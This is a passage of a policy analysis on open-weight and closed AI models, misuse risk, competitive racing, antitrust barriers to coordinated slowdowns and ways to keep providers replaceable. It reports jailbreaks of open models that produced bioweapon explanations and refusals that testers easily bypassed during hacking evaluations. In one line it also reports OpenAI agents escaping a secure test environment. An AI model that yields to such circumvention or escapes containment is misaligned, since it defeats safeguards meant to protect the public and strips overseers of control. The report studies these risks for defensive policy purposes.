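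Both studies tested beginners. People with training need less help to become dangerous, but I know of no laboratory trial that has tested them. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of its Mythos Preview model, PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario but did no laboratory work. Those who had the model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable.

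Both studies used models from mid-2025, and the laboratory trial used only closed ones. Open models have since overtaken those models on general benchmarks, so the results are a rough guide to the capabilities of models people could download by 2026, provided that the open models' knowledge of biology kept pace. Hong and colleagues used versions without the usual safety filters, which makes their trial more relevant to open models. The trial is less informative about the newest models, open or closed.

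Evaluations of recent open models in biology provide less evidence. *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security firm Mindgard got two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to explain how to make biological weapons. This shows that the safeguards failed, but not that the instructions would have worked or gone beyond what is available in a library. Mindgard also used elaborate prompts, a method that works on closed models too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

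Closed models are still easier to police. Vallance also reports that Anthropic detected and stopped attempts to use one of its models for work that could support biological weapons. Nobody could have done this if the attackers had been running a copy of the model on their own machines. Anthropic's safeguards have also become stricter since 2025, enough that users complained that Fable 5 refused basic questions about biology, so the difference between open and closed models is now larger than when the trials took place.

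### What open models can do in computer security

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a model can attack a simulated network directly. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, based on two sets of tests. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. But a determined attacker would work to get the best out of an open model, and AISI made no special effort to do so.

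Safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past its refusals. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block the development or use of attacks, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 was limited by its ability instead. It scored 32.2 per cent overall on the testers' set of Chrome flaws, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

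A weaker model may still appeal to an attacker if it is cheap. AISI calculated that one long attempt on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of ten attempts with Opus, an attacker could make more than 700 with DeepSeek, although extra attempts do not help with a step the model can't do at all.

Open models have since improved. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest model matched Anthropic's closed model of June 2026 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published the weights in November, about five months after Anthropic's model came out. Neither model completed the hardest network AISI has built, but OpenAI's closed GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both have, according to Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't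 Survive Its First Round*. Open models still trail closed ones by about the same number of months, but the models anyone can download are much more capable than they were a year ago.

### Misuse so far

The best-documented harm from open weights is synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making them. Offenders prefer these models because they work offline, where no company can detect or block the material. The marginal risk is large here because hosted image services can refuse such requests and report the users.

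The record on hacking is less clear. Casper and colleagues mention open models that people have fine-tuned for malicious tasks. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, September 2026) reports evidence that attackers use AI to improve fraudulent messages, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack. But it reports no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws, and it does not separate open models from closed ones.

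Özcan and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they warned against taking this as proof of safety. One reason is that a provider can find misuse of a closed model in its own records, while outsiders have no records to examine when someone runs a private copy of an open model. Published cases will therefore tend to understate the share of misuse that involves open models.

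### Safeguards that might survive release

Since users can undo refusals, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering documents about, say, dangerous pathogens out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance*, a study that *The Open-Weight Problem* summarises, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. On questions about biological threats, the filtered models did little better than guessing, and they stayed well below the unfiltered models even after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Their general abilities did not suffer, and filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing required.

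Casper, who worked on the study, says filtering made models about ten times as resistant to tampering as earlier methods had. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a question, and none of the defences in the study withstood an attacker who both supplied such information and trained the model further. The models were also tiny by current standards; Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large.

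Filtering has worked less convincingly in models that companies have released. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which the filtering used for gpt-oss was ineffective, and suggest that the results depend on the details of the method. They also doubt how well it can work for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the model's weights. AISI then found that the model matched Mythos 5, so although the filtering may have weakened it, it was still as capable as the best closed models of June.

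Modular training is meant to make a model learn dangerous material in a separate part of its weights, which the developer can leave out of the published version. Amodei called recent research on this by Anthropic and the company AE Studio promising, but he gave no results showing how well such a model resists tampering.

Methods that developers apply after the main training have done worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the best of them withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and ordinary training runs often take thousands.

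Developers can at least find out how bad the worst case is by having staff tamper with a copy of the model as a hostile user would, train it to be as harmful as possible, and measure the result. Such tests are especially important for open models, because attackers can work on the weights directly with few restrictions, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI ran one on gpt-oss and released the model after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models.

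In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this standard shifts whenever someone publishes a better model, and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability with no comparable test. Even a careful test covers only what the testers can achieve at the time, while attackers can work on the same weights for years with better methods. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

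### Attackers and defenders

More than 200 companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published in July. The signatories accept that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. They also say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

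Amodei, whose company Anthropic did not sign, replied that broad access may well help attackers more than defenders. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years. He wants mandatory tests before release to settle such questions. Both sides have commercial interests, since many signatories sell computing power or build on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

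The letter's argument is good for software. A developer that fixes a flaw can send the fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. Open models also help defenders whom closed providers turn away, as Hugging Face discovered during its break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

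Which of them is right depends largely on timing. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in January, the software's maker releases a fix in February, and an open model that can find the same flaw appears in June. A company that installs fixes within a month is safe by March. A hospital that takes a year is exposed to anyone with the open model from June until the following February. Sanabria observes that criminals still find plenty of targets with flaws that are years old, so slow updating is common.

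The closed model gave the defenders in this example a head start, which would be shorter if open models followed closed ones sooner. A longer delay therefore makes an open model safer to publish but a worse replacement for customers. Open models probably help software defenders more than attackers if they are released well after the best closed models, and help attackers more if they are released soon after.

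Amodei has the stronger argument in biology. The letter's argument that open models help defenders concerns cybersecurity, and it has no real equivalent for a pandemic. A vaccine has to go through trials, manufacturing and distribution, and giving every hospital an open model would do little to speed that up. Some defences, such as checks by the companies that make DNA to order, do not depend on who has which model. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends strengthening those checks, but they would be needed just as much if nobody published any weights.

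Amodei's scenario is about models more capable than those in the trials, and the trials did not show that a beginner could carry out such work. The case for caution in biology rests on how much damage a single success could do and how slowly anyone could respond. Caution also inconveniences customers least in biology, because few companies that want an alternative to a frontier provider need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. A developer could filter out that knowledge and still offer them a useful replacement. It can't filter out hacking skills in the same way, because programmers need a model that can find flaws so that they can fix them.

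## How competition between replaceable providers affects safety

Replaceability could make AI more dangerous even if every frontier model stayed closed. Testing a model, filtering its training data and watching for abuse all cost money and delay its release. A provider whose customers can easily leave may decide to do less of this, especially if its rivals already do less.

### Trading caution for speed

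*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this problem. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

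The winning team gets 1, and the losers get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives everyone 0. At e = 0, teams do not mind who wins, and at e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Gain and loss are equal when

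s = μ/(en)

or, if that exceeds 1, the teams take every precaution. Safety falls as teams join because each is less likely to win and so loses less by being careless, while a cut in safety gains it as much as before.

The table applies the model's formulas to an enmity of 0.5. When μ is 1, a team can make up for any lack of skill by dropping its precautions. When μ is 5, skill usually decides the race.

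| μ | Teams | Risk of disaster if teams know nobody's skill | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In this model, having more teams usually makes a disaster more likely, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. When everyone's skill is public, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows, and that lead tends to be smaller when there are more teams. Disaster is always least likely when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own.

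Frontier providers hide their unreleased models, but they publish test scores and can try each other's products, so the last column is probably closest to their situation. But the race model doesn't include customers, so a careless team cannot lose sales, and it assumes that the race ends with a single winner.

### Whether easy switching speeds up the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a race that is closer to a market. Companies race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have. With three companies, each therefore considers only a third of the danger its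 own haste creates.

| Case | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with arrival date half as decisive | 29 months | 49% |
| Three, with arrival date twice as decisive | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common limit on research | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 per cent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other figures depend on it. If the starting figure is 25 per cent instead, the common limit lowers it to about 4 per cent.

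The fourth and fifth rows matter most for replaceability. Gan notes that being first matters less if customers can switch to a later model. Portability might therefore make the race less intense, because a lead would be less permanent. But if customers move within days to whichever model is best, each month in the lead brings in more revenue. The race model leaves out revenue from customers, so it cannot be used to tell which effect is larger.

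Surprisingly, the model also implies that if every company published its findings about capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common limit. But actual open-weight releases come months late, so the leader keeps most of its head start. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, which would have access to the published findings.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in AI races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Those who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. The result is only suggestive for companies, which have lawyers, regulators and reputations that the participants lacked.

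### Vehicle tests and banks

Other industries offer evidence from real markets. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed more of the cars they tested and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The state restricted what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways they could attract more business.

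Two of the same researchers, Pierce and Snyder, explain how garages do this in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*. An inspector may test a borderline car repeatedly until it appears to pass, or commit outright fraud by testing a cleaner car in its place. Pierce and Snyder counted 27 American states that left testing to competing private firms and 11 that ran the test centres themselves. Auditors of AI models are in the same position as the garages if they compete for work from the developers they inspect.

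Credit ratings have a similar problem because the company that issues a bond pays for its rating. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well as a third agency, Fitch, took business from the two leaders.

Research on banks is more divided. Keeley (1990) argued that banks with valuable market power take fewer risks because they would lose that power if they failed. American banks with more market power held more capital. They also paid lower interest on large deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. But Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) pointed out that competition also lowers interest rates on loans, and borrowers who owe less interest have less reason to take risks. Schaeck, Cihak and Wolfe (2009) studied 45 countries and found fewer banking crises in the more competitive ones. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) combined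 both effects in a model in which more competition first makes banks safer and then, past some point, riskier.

Keeley's mechanism carries over easily to AI, because a provider that expects large future profits has more to lose from a scandal. Boyd and De Nicoló's mechanism depends on what borrowers do with cheaper loans, which has no obvious counterpart in AI. The emissions study fits best when a model's user wants something that endangers other people, just as a driver benefits from passing an emissions test while other people breathe the exhaust.

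### Promises that depend on rivals

Several frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some of these promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

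Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a comparable clause. The company could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, but it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Such clauses apply the idea of marginal risk. If a rival's release has made a safeguard largely pointless, a company need not lose customers by keeping it. But the clauses also let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

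In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This is the clearest documented case of a company weakening a commitment because of its rivals.

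The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made testing more efficient. That may be partly true, but automated tests do little to find dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation.

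### When customers reward safety

A monopolist may neglect safety too, because its customers have no alternative. After Microsoft defeated Netscape, it released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 and no major new version for five years, despite the browser's notorious security flaws. It didn't announce the next version until February 2005, three months after Firefox launched, and made security a main selling point.

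A company that competes for customers can also lose them by being careless. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that share a market in proportion to their speed, where one that skips precautions may be found out and then sells nothing. Suppose two careful companies each earn 50 and spend 2 on safety, which leaves them 48. If one skips the safety work and becomes one and a half times as fast, it earns 60 unless it is found out. Skipping is more profitable on average only if the chance of exposure is below 20 per cent, because at 20 per cent the company's expected earnings are 60 × 0.8, or 48.

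Competition makes a provider's faults more likely to be exposed, because its rivals have the skill and the motive to find them. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes competition for staff working the same way. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has a stake in this account because it also justifies Anthropic's decision to compete at the frontier. Anthropic's own retreat in February shows that the effect has limits.

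Customers who can easily switch providers have more reason to demand protection from failures that would hurt them than from failures that would hurt others. A company whose AI agent deletes its records will gladly pay for a more reliable one. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop strangers from making weapons, and it may resent them when they block its own work. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic because it found Anthropic's conditions too strict. Easy switching should therefore improve reliability but also press providers to loosen the safeguards that protect everyone else.

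### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If competition prevents any company from being careful alone, the obvious remedy is for all of them to coordinate. In Gan's model, when one of three companies slows to the safest pace, the others slow only a little, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the benefit of a rule that binds everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed a statement the following month asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

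Such an agreement may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms but condemn a few kinds without hearing a justification. These include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause is in form an agreement not to develop and release products.

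Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might refuse to count safety as one of them. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Felstead compares versions of a proposed scheme in which companies pause if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but the scheme would probably have little effect. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend legally than a formal pact, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. Commitment, verification and penalties would keep companies to a pause, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. Companies that lost in court could owe three times the damage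 they caused.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that their subscriptions are worth less if the companies agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

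The subscribers suing the AI companies object to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI slowed down by itself later that month, when it paused training after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment, according to Fortune. To win, the subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Executives can praise the same proposal without having agreed to carry it out.

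Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

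The suspicion has some basis. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning it. An equal slowdown would keep the leader in front, and talks about pace could easily become talks about prices or keeping newcomers out.

The companies may also not need a waiver for much of what they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If companies share test methods or failure reports, customers can still choose between competing products. Conflict with competition law is hard to avoid only when companies agree on how fast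 to move.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, avoids that conflict by not addressing how fast companies develop AI. It commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan calculates that if such audits raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of each company's computing power, the companies would race faster and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent.

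A law would solve the legal problem more cleanly, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. In November Amodei proposed legislation that included speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. But an American law would not bind Chinese developers, whose open-weight models trail by only a few months. Chinese developers could use the delay to catch up, which would make American providers easier to replace and could lead their customers to switch to developers the law doesn't cover.

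## Ways to keep providers replaceable without publishing frontier weights

Customers can become less dependent on an AI provider without anyone publishing its best model. Most ways of doing this add far less risk of misuse than publishing the model would, but they also protect customers less, because someone else still controls the model.

### Common protocols and exportable memories

The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools, already saves companies some of the work of switching providers. By December 2025 developers had built over 10,000 connections with it, according to SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation*. That month Anthropic gave the protocol to a new non-profit, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a plain-text format for telling coding agents how to work on a project. Neutral ownership is valuable because a company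 can change the terms of software that others rely on, as the owners of Redis and Terraform did.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, argues that developers can replace a model or vendor with less rework if an agent's abilities sit in shared protocols. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that agents can connect services that were never built to work together, so that a written instruction replaces a complex engineering project. That would loosen many older services' hold on their users. But the paper also warns of security holes, and of customers becoming locked in to the agent instead.

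In March 2026 Google began letting people import their whole chat history from a rival chatbot into Gemini (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). The tool did not support business accounts, and at launch it was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland.

Google has an obvious reason to make it easy for users to switch to its service, but leaving a provider depends on that provider. Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) reports that the main chatbots let users download their data but that direct transfers between companies remain rare. The Initiative, a non-profit that promotes portability, has worked with the AI company Inflection to develop a common format for conversations. It is also testing a registry of companies that it has checked for secure storage and proper consent, since a file of someone's private chats could do a lot of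 harm if the wrong people obtained it. Transferring chats therefore carries a privacy risk, but it doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

Portability mainly limits a provider's power to impose terms on its customers. It gives little protection against a sudden withdrawal of service unless customers have already copied their data, because they may be unable to export anything once the provider has closed their account.

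### Europe's orders on Android and the cloud

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI assistants free access to 11 features of Android, many of which it had reserved almost entirely for Gemini. About 60 per cent of European mobile users have Android devices. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, users will be able to call up a rival assistant by voice, let it see what is on the screen and have it carry out tasks in other apps, such as ordering a meal. Google must provide most of this by 1 August 2027, but has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

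The order deals with several tactics and failures that weakened earlier rules. Google must supply complete documentation and technical help, and it may not add unnecessary steps for users who choose a rival. When it improves one of the 11 features for its own services, it must offer the improvement to others at the same time.

An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do serious damage if criminals controlled it. Siddiqui (2026), in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*, reports Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep access bypasses safeguards and risks a security catastrophe. The Commission has responded with certification for five of the most sensitive features. Google may set security and privacy conditions, and independent bodies will help decide whether an app meets them. The decision is due within four weeks of an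 application. This is a sensible way to limit the risk, though Google could make the conditions hard to satisfy.

A second order requires Google to share anonymised search data from January 2027, at a price set by a formula. Chatbots that offer search can also apply for the data, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google has appealed against both orders on privacy and security grounds. The procedure that produced the orders can't lead to fines, so the Commission would need a separate investigation to impose them. Its investigations under the Digital Markets Act have taken about twice the 12 months it aims for, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes first Digital Markets Act review*.

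OpenAI and Anthropic may well gain most from the Android order, since they already have assistants that compete with Gemini. The order limits Google's power as the owner of the phone's software, but it does not help a company move its automated work from one frontier provider to another.

The EU's Digital Markets Act has no category for generative AI, and the Commission decided in April 2026 not to add one. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* that the Commission is examining whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, a category already in the law. A service normally qualifies if it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Cloud services long did not qualify because companies sell them mostly to organisations, which makes individual users hard to count. Users of models sold through an API would probably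 be hard to count too.

The Commission got around that difficulty for the cloud by investigating the companies' market position. On 8 December 2026 it designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers and gave the companies six months to comply. It found that the services' proprietary features make it hard for businesses to leave and that the companies' investments in AI reinforce this dependence (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*).

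Customers should gain continuous access to their data and more freedom to choose the software they run on these clouds. But Kirkwood (2026) points out in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* that few of the Act's other duties suit cloud services. A further inquiry, due to end in May 2027, is considering whether the duty behind the Android order could apply to clouds. If it did, a company might be able to keep its records and tools on Azure while using a model that runs elsewhere.

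### Buying from more than one supplier

A large buyer can demand protection against dependence on one vendor in its contracts without waiting for a regulator. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, as the memorandum is titled, directs agencies to consider data portability and long-term interoperability to avoid such dependence and its costs. It recommends contract terms on moving data and models, transferring knowledge and making prices transparent, according to a summary on JD Supra. It also directs agencies to look for new entrants and let them demonstrate their products.

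These terms help most when an agency can plan its departure from a vendor. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so it would not have applied to the Pentagon's classified uses of Claude. A vendor must also normally pass a federal security review before an agency can use its cloud AI, so a contract that makes data portable is of limited use in an emergency if no second vendor has passed.

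The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since issued its own AI clause for new contracts, in force from 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected that a draft might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then accepted some of the comments. A rule that excluded open models would deprive agencies of the kind of fallback that Hugging Face used during its break-in.

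A tested fallback is a second model that the customer has already approved, connected and tried on its own work. Suppose losing its AI model costs a company 50,000 a day, and replacing it takes 60 days without preparation but 3 days with a tested fallback. If the chance of losing the model is 2 per cent a year, the fallback saves an average of 0.02 × 57 × 50,000, or 57,000 a year. At 5 per cent it saves 142,500. A company that would lose only 5,000 a day would save a tenth as much, and might reasonably decide that repeated testing isn't worth the cost.

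Regularly giving the second supplier some real work is safer than keeping it in reserve, because faults show up early. The US Air Force got a similar benefit from dividing its engine orders. The second supplier must also be independent of the first. Kirkwood recounts how a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. Two models that run on the same cloud could fail together in such an outage, and two American models could become unavailable under the same government order.

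Having two suppliers adds very little misuse risk, since both models are already on sale. But it lets a buyer choose the supplier with looser conditions, as the Pentagon did.

### A host that keeps a withdrawn model running

Business software customers have long used escrow agreements to protect themselves if a supplier fails. The supplier deposits its source code with an independent agent, who releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, usually bankruptcy or the end of support. For AI, the developer would have to deposit the weights, the software that runs them and the filters that screen requests. A host with enough chips would need a licence to operate them, and the agent would have to run the model occasionally to check that the deposit works.

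Microsoft already has something close to this. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, its rights to use OpenAI's models last until 2032. During OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, reassured customers that the company had the rights and capability to carry on even if OpenAI disappeared. But Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and sells its models, so it is not an independent guardian of customers' interests. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, but this does not oblige anyone to keep serving the models.

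How much an escrow reduces a developer's power depends on which events trigger it. A developer would probably accept bankruptcy as a trigger, and perhaps the early retirement of a model. It would resist a trigger that let a customer keep the model after breaking the developer's conditions of use, with good reason if the customer were developing weapons. A neutral arbitrator could decide disputed cases, but the service would have to continue during arbitration for this to be of much use. Escrow does little to limit the developer's power over terms unless the licence also fixes a price.

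Several parties could still have the model shut down. A court could order the host to stop if the developer showed that the release breached their contract. The host's government or the developer's could also forbid the service. The US order on Fable 5 applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so moving the model to a European host would not have made its use lawful. A host abroad might be able to keep running the model despite such an order, but it could then lose its supply of American chips and software. Escrow therefore gives customers good protection against a developer's failure or change of mind, but little against a determined US government.

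The copy also becomes outdated, as Judge Katsas pointed out about the Pentagon's copy of Claude. A contract could require the developer to deposit each new version, but that wouldn't help if the developer went bankrupt and stopped making them.

Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. If each of n holders has an independent chance p of losing its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

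1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder has a 1 per cent chance of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 2 per cent with two holders and nearly 10 per cent with ten. A stolen copy can spread as widely as a published one, so escrow works best with very few, very well-protected hosts. Hosts also have to keep watching for abuse, because attackers will keep finding ways around the filters after the developer stops updating them.

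### Access for vetted users

Vetted access gives selected people capabilities that a provider withholds from the public. OpenAI restricts its Astra model this way, and Anthropic does the same with Mythos. If Hugging Face had registered as a defender before the break-in, vetted access could have prevented its requests from being refused. Vetted access can also reduce the power a developer gains from having more capable tools than everyone else, because it gives outsiders tools closer to those the developer's own staff use.

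In both programmes the company controls access, so users who depend on that access become more exposed to the company's decisions. An independent body could choose the users instead, with a right of appeal and a rule against removing anyone without notice. But each group the body admitted, such as the auditors and legislators on Forethought's list, would make it harder to keep criminals out.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, suggest two ways to give researchers access. One lets people with verified credentials download a restricted model, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank release sensitive records only to approved scientists. The other provides a sandbox where researchers can experiment with the model without receiving the weights. Only the download would let researchers keep using the model after the developer withdrew it,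 but it is also much riskier. If 200 approved researchers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking their copy, the chance of at least one leak would be 87 per cent. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online.

### Models run by governments

A government that fears being cut off can pay for its own model. Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, training data and code. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Apertus shows that a small country can build a usable public model, but it cannot replace a frontier model for difficult work.

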